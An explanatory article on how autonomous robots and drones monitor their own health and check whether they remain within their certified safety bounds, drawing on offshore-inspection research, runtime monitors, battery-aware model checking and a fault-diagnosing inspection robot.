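# Self-management and self-certification of autonomous systems against mission, safety and asset-integrity risks

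## What it means for a system to manage and certify itself

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. Self-management means that the system detects, diagnoses and handles faults in itself and changes in its surroundings while it runs. Self-certification means that it assesses, while running, whether it is still within the limits under which it was approved for use. Self-management comes from computing, where IBM promoted it in the early 2000s as a way to relieve overworked system administrators. Self-certification took shape around 2018 in British research on robots for oil rigs and wind farms. The question of whether a system is still within its approved limits now also arises for driverless cars and for software agents built on language models.

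### The three risks

For example, a wheeled robot might be inspecting an offshore substation, the platform where a wind farm's cables meet. Its operator is on shore and cannot see it. After the robot finishes the first of two corrosion scans, its battery starts to drain much faster than planned. The second scan is beyond a narrow gap between pipes. The robot can carry on, turn back or stop where it is.

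Carrying on serves the mission, since the remaining scan is half the task. Mission risk is the risk that the system fails to complete its task. But if the charge runs out in the gap, the robot will be stuck among expensive machinery. That is asset-integrity risk, the risk of damage to valuable equipment, which covers both the robot and the structure it inspects. Turning back gives up the scan to save the robot, though the journey home also uses charge and also runs between pipes. It takes time as well. The trade magazine Offshore Engineer (2020) reported that one type of inspection robot works for three to four hours per charge and takes about twice as long to recharge.

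Stopping in place avoids a collision and saves some power for the radio, but somebody then has to travel out and fetch the robot. That trip adds to the safety risk, which is the risk that the system harms people, and the owner bought the robot partly to keep people off the platform.

*Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics* (Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of a similar case on land, at a training site laid out like an offshore substation. The robot did both scans, and on its way back the researchers triggered three simulated faults: an overheating motor, a program overloading the computer and a low battery. Each fault had a warning threshold, at which the software asked the operator whether to stop, and a fault threshold, at which it stopped the robot and notified the operator. The battery reached its fault threshold, so the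 robot stopped short of its base and waited for recovery.

The same design also had a recovery strategy that sends a faulty robot to a safe, accessible area, so even within one project there was more than one appropriate response to a weak battery. Because the faults were introduced in code, the trial shows that the stopping rule works once a fault registers, but not how well the robot would detect a real battery deteriorating.

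The three risks overlap. *Asset integrity*, a page from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, lists protecting people as a reason to look after equipment, along with productivity and less downtime. A corroded beam, for example, is an asset-integrity problem that also becomes a safety risk when someone stands under it. The definitions do not rank the risks, so a designer has to. In the trial, the designers put the robot's integrity above the mission.

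### Self-management

*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) gives the best-known description of self-management. Companies were running software with tens of millions of lines of code on machines from many vendors, with hundreds of settings that few people knew how to tune. Kephart and Chess, both IBM researchers, expected such systems to become too complex for even the most skilled administrators to manage, and saw self-management as the only solution. The name "autonomic" refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious attention.

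Self-management has four aspects. In self-configuration, a new component fits itself into the system according to general policies. In self-optimisation, the system keeps tuning its own settings. In self-healing, it finds and repairs faults, and in self-protection, it defends itself against attacks and spreading failures.

All of this runs on one control loop. Each self-managing unit has a managed element, which is an ordinary piece of hardware or software, and an autonomic manager that controls it. The manager monitors the element and its surroundings, analyses the measurements, plans a response and executes it. The four steps share a store of knowledge. In the robot's case:

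- Monitoring reads the battery's voltage and current.
- Analysis compares the drain with what the distance should have cost, and finds that the remaining charge will not cover both the scan and the trip home.
- Planning weighs carrying on, turning back and stopping.
- Execution sends the command to the wheels.

The shared knowledge holds the map, the mission, the thresholds and the battery's usual behaviour. If the stored figure for the battery's capacity is two years old, the analysis and every step after it will be wrong, even though the loop itself runs normally.

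Kephart and Chess illustrate self-healing with an accounting system that installs five new software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system returns to its old version, uses log files and the dependencies between modules to work out which of the three caused the fault, and sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the module. People also set the system's goals. Kephart and Chess warned that a self-managing system reduces everyday human error but magnifies any mistake in those goals. They wanted systems that behave reasonably even when someone has specified the goals wrongly, and listed this among the unsolved engineering problems.

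A loop like this can keep a robot working towards its goal without assessing whether there are still grounds to let it work, which is a question for certification.

### Certificates and the evidence behind them

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins et al., 2018) defines the basic terms. Regulations are the rules, policies and laws by which a recognised authority seeks to ensure that people design and operate systems safely. Standards are documents, usually from a panel of experts, that give guidance on how to prove compliance. Certification is an independent body's finding that a system complies with the regulations, and this finding is more legal than scientific. *Certification of Safe and Trusted Robotic Inspection of Assets* (Dinmohammadi, Flynn et al., 2018) likewise states that a certificate means the law can treat a system as "safe enough", but does not guarantee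 that the system is safe.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such checks, makes the independence in that definition precise by sorting checks according to who carries them out. A first-party check comes from the person or organisation that provides the thing under assessment, or that is itself under assessment. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a buyer. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Certification is a third-party statement, as IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) confirms. A provider's own statement is a "declaration", which is a separate term in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a document that reproduces the ISO/IEC wording. In this vocabulary, "self-certification" is nearly a contradiction in terms, and a robot cannot be any of the parties because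 they are all persons or organisations.

A body needs evidence before it certifies a system, and engineers produce that evidence in several ways. Verification checks that a system matches its stated requirements. In formal verification, the strictest kind, engineers write the requirements in mathematical form and prove that the system meets them. The most popular method is model checking, which uses a program to compare the requirements with every possible execution of the system. The proof covers a simplified version of the real world, because no finite model can capture all of it. Validation checks that the finished system behaves as intended in the place where it will work. A robot can pass verification by meeting a requirement to stop within half a metre, but still fail validation if half a metre is too far on a crowded platform.

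An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety. It starts from one broad claim, splits it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Campean, Kabir and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* that safety arguments also rest on assumptions, such as how often parts fail, where the system will operate and how well a human operator will respond to events.

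Other tools work after deployment. A runtime monitor is a component that compares a system's behaviour with a stated requirement while the system runs. If the behaviour does not meet the requirement, the monitor may log the event, alert the user or start a countermeasure. Fisher and colleagues favour monitors partly because they are simple, which often makes them easier to verify than the whole system.

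Prognostics predicts a part's remaining useful life, which is how long it will still perform well enough. Dinmohammadi and colleagues take a robot's lithium-ion battery as their example. Irreversible chemical reactions shrink its capacity over time, and how deeply the robot drains it affects how long it lasts. Prognostics estimates how much longer the battery will be fit for the robot's rounds, whereas the charge gauge shows whether the robot can finish today's round. In the work they describe, researchers fitted a statistical model to NASA's published battery tests and used 40 learning cycles to predict the remaining life. However, most of the data that working robots collect comes from periods when nothing was wrong, so they include few examples of the failures a model has to predict.

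### Four things called self-certification

The word has at least four uses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In regulation, self-certification means that the manufacturer, rather than the machine itself, states that the product meets the rules. "Self-declaration" is a clearer name.

Roboticists often use "self-certification" to mean a robot's diagnosis of its own health. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, want a robot to certify its "state of health" during a mission by confirming that its motors are cool enough, its computer is not overloaded and its battery is charged.

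Fisher and colleagues use "self-certification" in a narrower, more demanding sense, to mean a check on whether the system "remains within the bounds under which it was certified". These bounds are the conditions and behaviour that the original certification assumed and covered. To make the check, a system needs an up-to-date description of itself and a precise description of the bounds. It can then detect that it is leaving them, or is about to, and act to keep the problem from growing.

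In the most ambitious use, a system that left its bounds would reassess itself and grant itself a new certificate. Fisher and colleagues do not expect a system to be able to do this.

A health diagnosis and a bounds check can give different results for the same robot. If a certification body approved the substation robot for dry floors, the robot would be out of bounds in a puddle even with every part in perfect order. A robot with a worn motor may be in poor health but still well within bounds, if the safety case allowed for that much wear.

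Fisher and colleagues connect their use of "self-certification" with the manufacturer's, writing that a system that monitors its own compliance effectively certifies itself on the manufacturer's behalf. This fits the ISO/IEC scheme fairly well, because it treats the robot's finding as a first-party check for which an organisation is responsible.

### The call for robots to certify themselves

Much of this work began with a letter published in *Nature* in January 2018, *Train robots to self-certify their safe operation*. Robu, Flynn and Lane (2018) proposed that robots that inspect oil and gas equipment, offshore wind turbines, subsea power networks and nuclear reactors "should be required to self-certify" that they can operate safely. They argued that a robot that adapts to unexpected surroundings may learn a flawed model of them, or a risky habit, and then endanger both its own operation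 and the asset it came to inspect or repair, "with potentially catastrophic consequences". They proposed that the robot collect data as it works and check them against its mission plan, with minimal input from human operators.

That remedy has two difficulties. First, following a mission plan does not certify a robot, because the robot can follow it exactly in conditions that no certifier considered. Second, the robot that may have learned the flawed model also collects the data for the check. If a distance sensor has drifted, the robot's map is wrong, and the readings that should expose the error come from the same sensor. This is a common-cause failure: one fault or mistaken assumption defeats both a system and the check on it. Dinmohammadi and colleagues recognise that drift can give a robot a false picture of the world. They describe algorithms, which a researcher tested on an underwater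 vehicle, that keep working through sensor failures and detect a failed thruster. These algorithms help with known kinds of fault, but a model that a robot has taught itself may be flawed in ways not yet known.

Robu and Flynn also co-wrote the paper in which Fisher and colleagues, in the same year, settled on the check against certified bounds. By 2021 the request had become a general expectation. Campean and colleagues write that autonomous systems, from cars and drones to medical devices, should manage and certify themselves against risks to the mission, to safety and to asset integrity. They do not attribute the expectation to any regulator, and the machines of the time did not yet meet it. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed the robots available for offshore wind farms that year and found none that could certify its own health while running.

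### Why a certificate goes out of date

A certificate describes a system and its surroundings at the time of assessment. Afterwards, the robot's wheels wear down, a technician swaps a sensor, and the platform gets new pipework. Fisher and colleagues assume that both the system and its environment will drift beyond the conditions the certifier examined. The owner can then recall the robot for recertification or, if the change does not affect safety, let it keep working. Self-certification is supposed to help the owner choose, since recalling the robot for every change would make it useless and never recalling it would make the certificate meaningless. Campean and colleagues describe the problem in terms of evidence, because design-stage assurance rests on static assumptions while an adaptive system's behaviour keeps changing.

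Some of those assumptions may be wrong from the start. According to Fisher and colleagues, current approaches to certification often assume that

- the system will meet a finite set of hazards and failures;
- people can identify all of them beforehand;
- the set will not change over the system's life;
- engineers can therefore go through the set, assess each risk and provide a mitigation for it.

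A complex autonomous system can face a nearly infinite number of situations, so no safety analysis is exhaustive. If someone uses the system in a way its designer did not anticipate, the analysis may fail completely. The required failure probabilities can also be too low to demonstrate. Aviation typically requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. Standards offer little help. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) found that most of them contain little, if anything, about autonomy or uncertainty.

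Self-certification addresses only part of this list. It suits hazards that the engineers foresaw but that become more likely during the system's life, because a monitor can track them. But the monitors come from the original certification, so if the original analysis missed a hazard, no monitor checks for it and the system will keep reporting that it is within bounds.

### Four questions to ask

The statement that a system "certifies itself" is not very informative unless it also specifies who set the requirement, who measures, who judges the measurement against the requirement, and who acts on the result. Different people or systems may do each of these, and the harm a fault causes depends on which step it affects.

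In the substation trial, people set the requirement. An experienced operator can alter the fault thresholds while planning a mission, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that a badly chosen threshold can favour the mission at the expense of the robot's health. The robot measured its own charge. When the charge fell to the warning threshold, the operator decided whether to stop, but at the fault threshold the software made that decision and halted the robot. Nobody independent of the project took part in any of these steps, so in ISO/IEC terms the robot's "self-certification" was a first-party check of its own health.

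## A drone that checks itself against its certificate

Fisher and colleagues defined self-certification and also designed a machine that could do it. Their worked example is a drone whose radio antenna is damaged in flight. In the substation trial, one program both evaluated the battery reading and stopped the robot. The drone's design separates these tasks. Health sensors take measurements, a runtime monitor checks them against a requirement set by the people who certified the aircraft, and a decision-making program acts on the result. Fisher and colleagues propose this as a framework and report no trial of it, so the example can only show whether the reasoning is sound.

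### One agent and four models

The "agent" is the program that makes the high-level choices a pilot used to make, and lower-level software carries them out. Fisher and colleagues want a "rational" agent, one written in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. A belief is a statement that the program currently stores as true, such as "the antenna works". Because the grounds for each choice are explicit, an engineer can find out why the agent chose one option over another.

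The agent draws on four models.

The **safety model** comes from the original certification. It holds the safety case's assumptions, expectations and mitigations in a form that the agent can query to check whether a situation breaks the safety bounds. It has to cover both the machine and its surroundings, and the effects of both acting and doing nothing. Dinmohammadi and colleagues give the example of the air downwind of an oil rig or a turbine, which can be too turbulent for a small drone. Calculating the airflow on board would take too much computing power, so they propose that engineers prepare risk maps in advance for a range of wind speeds and directions.

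The **self model** describes the drone's parts, how they fit together and how each should behave. It starts from the design, and health sensors and prognostics keep it up to date. For example, it might include an expected rate of 20 reports a second for a sensor. If the rate drops to 10, the agent can infer a malfunction and ignore the sensor, rely on others, change the mission or notify the operator. A sensor that reports on time but with wrong values is harder to detect, and for that the self model also needs a description of plausible data.

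The **task model** lists goals, jobs and schedules. For an offshore drone, these are mainly the inspections its owner needs. The agent plans from this list, taking the limits from the safety model and the drone's current capabilities from the self model.

The **interaction model** covers how the drone deals with people, including what information the operator must receive and how the drone should explain a decision. It can be as simple as a menu or as elaborate as a model of what the user expects and trusts.

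Dinmohammadi and colleagues call the self model and the safety model vital for self-certification. For instance, if the battery loses a tenth of its capacity, the self model records the loss and the safety model determines whether it puts the drone outside the limits of its certificate.

### The damaged antenna

In the example, the interaction model contains one requirement, in a notation called temporal logic that expresses statements about timing:

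□ ◇≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

The square means "always" and the diamond with its subscript means "at some point within one second". Under this formula, at every moment of the flight, the drone must send its flight status to the user at a ground control station within the next second, so the gap between two reports may never be longer than a second.

The self model contains a definition:

working(antenna) ⇔ send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user)

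The double arrow means "if and only if" and the wedge means "and". The antenna counts as working if and only if the drone can both send information to the user and receive information from them.

Then the antenna suffers damage, and the design responds in six steps:

1. The health sensors indicate the damage.
2. The self model changes, and the agent acquires the belief ¬working(antenna), where ¬ means "not".
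3. A runtime monitor attached to the safety model infers ¬send(x, user), meaning that the drone cannot send.
4. A drone that cannot send can never meet the one-second requirement, so the monitor treats the requirement as violated.
5. The monitor alerts the agent to a safety-critical communication failure.
6. The agent assesses how serious the failure is and chooses a response.

If the agent finds that the antenna has only stopped receiving, the drone can keep sending and still satisfy the requirement. The agent may also find another way to communicate, perhaps after reconfiguring some software. If nothing else works, the drone makes an emergency landing. In every case, the agent uses the interaction model to decide how to deal with the people involved.

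### A gap in the logic

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. The definition of "working" has two conditions, so "not working" means only that at least one of them has failed. In symbols, ¬(send ∧ receive) is equivalent to ¬send ∨ ¬receive, where ∨ means "or". There are four possible states:

| Can send | Can receive | Antenna "working" | Status report every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible |
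| Yes | No | No | Possible |
| No | Yes | No | Impossible |
| No | No | No | Impossible |

The monitor's inference is right for the last two rows and wrong for the second, where the drone can send but not receive. Fisher and colleagues mention this case when they list the agent's responses, so the agent in their example considers a possibility that the monitor has just ruled out.

The agent's second look could correct the mistake only with information that this self model lacks. The model has a single entry for the antenna, which is "not working" in three of the four rows. To find out that the transmitter still works, the agent would need a test or a more detailed model.

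The mistake produces a false alarm, which is better than a missed hazard. But a drone that makes an emergency landing with a working transmitter has abandoned its mission and come down in an unplanned place, which increases the risk to the drone and anyone below. There may be good reasons to land a drone that cannot receive commands, but they belong in a requirement about receiving, because the one-second rule covers only sending.

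Replacing the single entry with two, can_send(antenna) and can_receive(antenna), fixes this. The monitor for status reports then depends only on the first, and a separate monitor for incoming commands depends on the second. "Working" can remain as a summary for the maintenance crew.

However, the health sensors then have to show separately whether the drone can transmit and whether it can receive. A reading that shows a cracked antenna may not reveal which function has failed, and in that case the correct entry is "unknown". A reply from the ground would confirm that a message got through, but a drone that cannot receive will not get the reply. It would need other evidence, such as a measurement of the power leaving the transmitter.

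A stricter rule for monitors would also have prevented the mistake. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) uses one that was already standard for monitors that look ahead. The monitor checks every future that a model of the system still allows, given the events so far. It returns "violated" if all of those futures break the requirement, "satisfied" if all of them meet it, and "inconclusive" if they differ. If the antenna is damaged but its condition is unknown, the drone still sends a status report every second in some possible futures, so the verdict would be "inconclusive". That is a reason to test the transmitter before declaring an emergency.

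Ferrando and colleagues applied the rule to a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store and must abort its mission if it measures high radiation. After a high reading, the monitor ruled out completion of the mission two events before the rover announced the abort. These verdicts hold only if the rover behaves as its model describes, so when it does something the model does not allow, the monitor gives a fourth verdict, "rejected".

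Looking ahead also takes time. Monitoring the rover took under 2 milliseconds per event, but monitoring a densely connected artificial model with 200 states took about 700 milliseconds, which would use up most of the drone's one-second limit.

### What engineers can prove

The agent is the part best suited to proof. Dinmohammadi and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers replaced a drone's pilot with a rational agent that followed a few of the Rules of the Air, aviation's traffic rules. Model checking found that two of the chosen rules conflicted, and the researchers changed the agent's logic. A person could see this conflict by reading the rules, so the result shows that the method catches a known problem. The researchers then simulated a flight from Aberporth in Wales to Sumburgh in Shetland with another aircraft approaching head-on, and the agent correctly turned right.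 Thousands of further simulations with different sensor ranges could show when the drone would fail to keep a safe distance.

Dennis and Fisher, who both worked on the 2018 paper, develop this side of the design in *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2020). They put the key decisions in a separate symbolic agent whose intentions can be inspected, so engineers can check what the system was trying to achieve as well as what it did. They apply the approach to robots, vehicles and machine ethics.

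A proof about the agent covers how it acts on its beliefs, but does not show that those beliefs are true. If the monitor wrongly reports that the drone cannot transmit, even a fully verified agent may land it.

The other parts vary in how far proof can reach:

- **Safety monitors** are usually simple enough for engineers to verify formally.
- **Plans** made from the task model are also open to formal checks, for example that a plan balances the inspections against the risks and the drone's abilities.
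- **The self model** needs a formal description of each component, and engineers can repeat the verification when a component changes. The difficulty is to connect the description with what the component really contains. Robots also depend on middleware, the software layer between programs and hardware, which engineers usually just assume to be correct.
- **The interaction model** is out of reach, because Fisher and colleagues see no feasible way to verify it formally. Its success depends on how particular people respond in a particular setting, so engineers have to test it with users.

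Fisher and colleagues also suggest verifying the whole system. Engineers would combine a model of the drone with a model of an environment in which subsystems can fail at any time, then use a model checker to examine every state that can result. A pass would prove that the modelled drone stays safe through every modelled failure, covering more cases than any programme of test flights could.

The proof would cover only the failures included in the model, and the antenna example shows how easily one can be missed. If the antenna in the model can only work or fail as a whole, the checker never examines a drone that can send but not receive. Even if the model included that case, the proof might not expose the false alarm. An emergency landing may count as a safe outcome, so a drone that lands at every antenna fault could pass. To catch the error, engineers would have to add a requirement, such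 as one that forbids the drone from landing because of an antenna fault while it can still send.

### Why people write the monitors by hand

The monitors are meant to check the drone against its original certification during flight, so their value depends heavily on how faithfully they reproduce it. Fisher and colleagues planned to write them by hand at first. Safety cases are large, informal documents, and software could extract monitors from them only if they gave enough detail in a predictable place and a known format. The monitors also have to be light enough not to slow the drone down.

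*Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP* (Luckcuck, 2020) illustrates the work involved with MASCOT, a system of robot arms for maintenance inside the JET fusion reactor in England. An operator moves one set of arms, and a second set inside the reactor copies the movement. A planned upgrade would let the reactor arms do some repetitive jobs by themselves. The arms on the operator's side would then copy the reactor arms and could hit the operator, so the safety design halved the speed limit in autonomous mode.

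Luckcuck translated six of the design's seven safety functions into CSP, a notation that describes a system as processes exchanging events. The result had about 810 lines and 321 states. He says this kind of translation can be time-consuming and dependent on expertise in formal modelling.

It did find a flaw involving the foot pedal that switched between the two modes. The operator could press the pedal after the system had registered an unsafe speed but before it had stopped the arms, which would change the speed limit during the emergency. The MASCOT team confirmed that this was wrong, and Luckcuck added a process to the model that gave the speed check priority. An automatic translator might have copied the flaw into the monitor.

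However, the monitor was not ready for live use. It checked a recorded sequence of 193 events in 0.15 seconds, but took 6.8 seconds to check the same sequence live because it went back to the beginning after every new event. By 2026 this problem was largely solved for small models. The part of Ferrando and colleagues' monitor that does the same job took 0.19 milliseconds per event on the rover. Luckcuck built the test sequences from old logs and conversations with the team because the upgraded arms did not exist yet, and left automatic extraction from safety cases to future work.

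### Adding the battery to the proof

The self model is useful only if it describes each part realistically, and the battery is a good test of this. In *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics and Health* (2019), Zhao, Osborne, Fisher, Flynn, Robu and colleagues examined what happens to a formal proof when the battery in the model ages and weakens as real ones do.

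Zhao and colleagues modelled a drone stationed in the middle of an offshore wind farm, where 36 turbines stand 500 metres apart in a six-by-six grid. An inspection takes 15 minutes and a recharge about an hour and a half. The model has around 100,000 states and four modules, which represent the drone, the grid, the wind and the battery. They analysed it with PRISM, a model checker that calculates how likely each outcome is.

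Earlier studies had mostly treated a battery like a fuel tank, with a fixed capacity and a constant rate of use. Zhao and colleagues changed both assumptions. In their model, capacity falls by about 0.2 per cent with each recharge. The battery also drains faster as it empties, because its voltage drops and the motors must draw more current for the same power. The charge that an action uses, in ampere-hours (Ah), is

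C = (E × t) / (V × T)

where E is the battery's energy, t the length of the action, V the voltage and T the flying time that a full battery gives. For a 180 watt-hour battery that lasts half an hour, a 15-minute inspection at 25 volts uses (180 × 0.25) / (25 × 0.5) = 3.6 Ah. At 20 volts the same inspection uses 4.5 Ah, a quarter more.

The drone follows a simple safety rule. Before it takes off, flies to a turbine or starts an inspection, it predicts how much charge will remain after the inspection. If the prediction is below a reserve, normally 30 per cent, it goes back to recharge. Zhao and colleagues tried two reserves and two kinds of weather with a new 11 Ah battery:

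| Reserve | Chance of a wind change before each action | Mission success | Expected time | Expected recharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 100% | 78 hours | 43 |
| 25% | 10% | 91% | 65 hours | 35 |
| 30% | 30% | 100% | 125 hours | 72 |
| 25% | 30% | 89% | 94 hours | 53 |

Lowering the reserve by five points saves time but loses roughly one mission in ten. The time saved is overstated, because the average includes missions that ended early when the battery ran out. The table quantifies the trade-off between mission risk and asset-integrity risk, which designers otherwise have to settle by judgement.

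With the 30 per cent reserve, the drone always succeeded with an 11 Ah battery but, strangely, was less likely to succeed with one of 12 to 13 Ah. One failed mission in the model shows why. After 22 recharges, a 12.8 Ah battery had faded to 12.2 Ah. The drone reached a corner of the wind farm with 10.9 Ah left, and the wind rose. The inspection would leave 3.7 Ah, just over 30 per cent, so the drone went ahead. The flight home in high wind then used 3.2 Ah, and the remaining 0.5 Ah was not enough to land.

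The rule includes the charge needed to reach and inspect the turbine, but the drone has to fly home on the reserve. A 30 per cent reserve was too little for the return from a far corner in high wind. A new 11 Ah battery would have had only about 23 per cent left after the same inspection, so the drone would have turned back. The larger battery takes the drone outside the conditions under which the proof held, even though it looks like a harmless upgrade. Zhao and colleagues found that a higher reserve removes the dip.

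The simpler battery models showed no dip, so engineers who relied on them would have missed the danger. The models also underestimated the mission time by up to about 8 hours or overestimated it by up to about 25 hours.

In this study, a success rate of 100 per cent means only that the modelled drone never ran out of charge, because Zhao and colleagues left out every other kind of failure. They also modelled just two wind speeds. Their battery prognostics were hypothetical, and they assumed that engineers would do both the prognostics and the proof in a laboratory before the mission. Running both in flight might take too much computing power, so they suggested using the recharging stops. Computers at the base would update the battery model from the latest flight logs and repeat the verification, so that the proof for the next flight reflected the battery's current state. They also left this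 to future work.

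## An inspection robot that diagnoses its own faults

The drone with the damaged antenna exists only as a design, but researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh built self-diagnosis into a real robot. They used the Clearpath Husky A200, the same wheeled model later used in the substation trial. *Self-Certification and Safety Compliance for Robotics Platforms* (Zaki, Flynn and colleagues, 2020) describes the overall framework, and *Reliability and Safety of Autonomous Systems Based on Semantic Modelling for Self-Certification* (Zaki, Dunnigan and colleagues, 2021) explains how the robot reasons about its faults. The robot has a working self model of the kind Fisher and colleagues proposed, but it covers only hardware.

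### A map of parts and relations

The self model is an ontology, a machine-readable description of things and how they relate. The Husky's ontology records the name and current status of each part, such as a motor or the battery. A program called a reasoner draws conclusions from these facts and a set of if-then rules.

Most earlier diagnostic systems matched symptoms to the faults that cause them. Zaki and colleagues argue that symptoms and faults can't be separated this way on a real robot. A hot motor may be a symptom of trouble in the motor driver (the circuit that supplies its current) and may also damage something else. One fault can have several symptoms, and different faults can have the same symptom. Some parts have no sensor, so their faults show up only in other parts. The Husky's ontology therefore links the states of parts directly, without labelling them as symptoms or faults.

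It has seven relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | One state brings about another | A jammed wheel heats the motor |
| Implication | Whenever one statement is true, so is the other | If the motor is turning, it has power |
| Prevention | One state stops another from occurring | A blown fuse keeps the motor from starting |
| Hierarchy | One part ranks above another | The drive system is above the motor |
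| Composition | A strong link between a whole and its part | A motor and its windings |
| Aggregation | A looser link between a whole and its part | The robot and a radar mounted on it |
| Optional | A part that the whole can do without | A second camera |

The first three can take a modal verb that shows how certain they are. "Must" means absolutely certain, "would" really certain, "should" very likely, "might" or "may" possible, and "could" less possible. Saying that a jammed wheel "might cause" a hot motor is therefore weaker than saying that it "must cause" one. These verbs are ranked but have no numerical probabilities attached, so the reasoner cannot calculate how likely a chain of two "mights" is.

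An expert on the Husky's hardware helped the researchers write the model. Their approach also allows machine learning to find parts whose readings rise and fall together, which people can then link in the model using one of the seven relations. But a correlation between two temperatures does not show which part is heating the other.

### A state machine for each part

A state machine lists the states that something can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Zaki and colleagues built one for each critical part of the Husky, using three sources of information:

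- Sensors supply states such as "low current" and "high temperature".
- Datasheets supply normal states such as "off", "ready" and "working".
- Experience and historical data supply possible states such as "broken" and "ageing".

A sensor reading, the passage of time, the robot's location or an outside event can trigger a change of state. For example, a part might go from "on" to "ready" after warming up for five seconds. A collision "may" move it to "broken", where "may" again shows that the change is uncertain.

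The battery has sensors for voltage and charge, the motor for temperature, and the motor driver for temperature and current. The wheel has no sensors in this model, so its state machine contains only normal and possible states, including "stuck".

The researchers then connected the state machines by cause and effect. High temperature in the driver may cause high temperature in the motor, and vice versa. A stuck wheel may also heat the motor, but a hot motor does not jam the wheel.

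### Diagnosing an overheating motor

Suppose that the right-hand motor becomes too hot during an inspection. The diagnosis takes six steps:

1. About once a second, the robot's software copies the latest sensor readings into the ontology.
2. A rule compares the motor's temperature with a reference value, usually from the datasheet.
3. The temperature is above the reference value, so the rule fires and the reasoner records that the motor has entered its "high temperature" state.
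4. A similar rule finds that the motor driver is also too hot.
5. The ontology contains two possible causes of the motor's state, a hot driver and a stuck wheel.
6. The reasoner has a fact about the driver but cannot conclude anything about the wheel. Zaki and colleagues take this as confirmation that the driver heated the motor.

The first four steps are sound if the sensors and reference values are accurate. The last step is unsound even then, because the wheel has no sensor. Whether the wheel was turning freely or jammed, the reasoner would have no direct evidence about it, so the lack of a conclusion is not evidence for either. The logic behind the ontology likewise treats a fact that is absent from the map as unknown rather than false.

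A jammed wheel could produce the same readings. The jam makes the motor draw more current through the driver, so both parts can overheat. An operator who trusted the diagnosis might replace a working driver and leave the cause of the jam, such as a piece of cable wrapped around the axle.

The reasoner reports a possible stuck wheel if the motor is hot and every part above it in the hierarchy is healthy. This works while the jammed wheel has heated only the motor. Once the driver is hot too, the condition no longer holds and the driver becomes the suspected fault, so a worsening jam can make the diagnosis less accurate.

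Blaming the driver is also a problem because its relation with the motor is symmetric, and Zaki and colleagues grant that either could have heated the other. When they summarise their tests, they conclude only that one of two connected hot parts might be affecting the other, and these readings can't support a stronger conclusion.

More evidence could narrow the possibilities. With new readings every second, the reasoner could check which part heated up first. It could also compare the speed the software requested with the distance the robot covered, which would give indirect evidence about the wheel.

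If the motor is about to burn out, the robot should stop whatever the cause. If it has time to try something else, the cause matters, because reversing might free a jammed wheel but would not fix a faulty motor driver.

### The tests and their numbers

Zaki and colleagues first tested the ontology in simulation, then on the real robot before its missions, and finally in live missions of 5 to 30 minutes in a mock offshore confined space. They induced faults at random intervals. There were five test cases:

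- predicting low battery voltage;
- predicting high temperature in the motor driver;
- diagnosing simultaneous faults in the motor and its driver;
- finding the root cause when two parts affect a third;
- suspecting a fault in the wheel, which has no sensor.

The system passed all five. It also handled some unplanned faults. These are arguably better evidence than the planned ones, because the researchers had not chosen them to suit the rules, but the paper gives no count.

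The paper also does not report how often the system missed a fault or raised a false alarm. These rates cannot be worked out from the five cases. Even if the cases had been a random sample of faults, five passes would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a system that fails on up to 45 per cent of faults. False alarms matter because the checks are so frequent. A rule that runs every second runs 1,800 times in a half-hour mission, so one false alarm per thousand checks would interrupt about five missions in six.

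In the researchers' tests, the ontology took up only 2 KB before receiving any data, but once loaded it needed on average about 25 times as much space as the raw data. For example, 112 KB of readings became an ontology of 2,800 KB. The reasoner processed an ontology of 2,200 KB in 10 milliseconds, which is 1% of the one-second interval between readings.

Zaki and colleagues measured that time on a separate PC, using sensor data transferred after the mission, so that they could time the reasoning alone. On the robot, the reasoner has to share a computer with navigation, mapping and planning.

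The amount of data is another limit. At a ratio of 25 to 1, a 2,200 KB ontology holds about 88 KB of readings. A half-hour mission has 1,800 snapshots, so each gets about 50 bytes, enough for only a few values. A fuller record would soon push the ontology past 2,200 KB, so the robot needs a rule for discarding old data. But discarding too much would remove the history that shows a part slowly getting worse.

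### A mission that ended early

The substation trial put this ontology into a larger design, which Mitchell and colleagues call a "symbiotic system of systems". The robot, its software, the site and a remote operator share information and can do things together that none could do alone. They borrow terms from biology to describe the relationships between these parts. In mutualism both sides benefit, in commensalism one benefits and the other is unaffected, and in parasitism one benefits at the other's expense. A program is parasitic, for example, if it uses so much computing power that it delays the robot's other software.

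They divide their plans into two tiers. In the first, "adapt and survive", the robot has to complete a fixed mission without breaking its safety rules, while assessing threats from its surroundings and its own condition and sharing what it knows with the operator. In the second, "adapt and thrive", it would also assess unforeseen circumstances and suggest better ways to carry out a mission with several objectives. The trial covered only the first tier.

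An operator began by driving the Husky around the site to make a map, then marked the places to inspect. The robot drove to each by itself and scanned for corrosion with a radar. The three simulated faults came on the way back:

| Fault | What the robot did | What the operator saw |
|---|---|---|
| Motor temperature rising towards its limit | Continued | A warning of possible overheating |
| Software using too much memory or processing power | Continued | A second warning |
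| Low battery | Stopped where it was and waited for recovery | An error message, with the robot's base shown in red |

The operator saw all this in a digital twin, a computer model of the robot and the site updated with live data. An augmented-reality view could show the same red highlight over the real robot. Someone on shore can then learn which part has a problem as well as that the robot has stopped.

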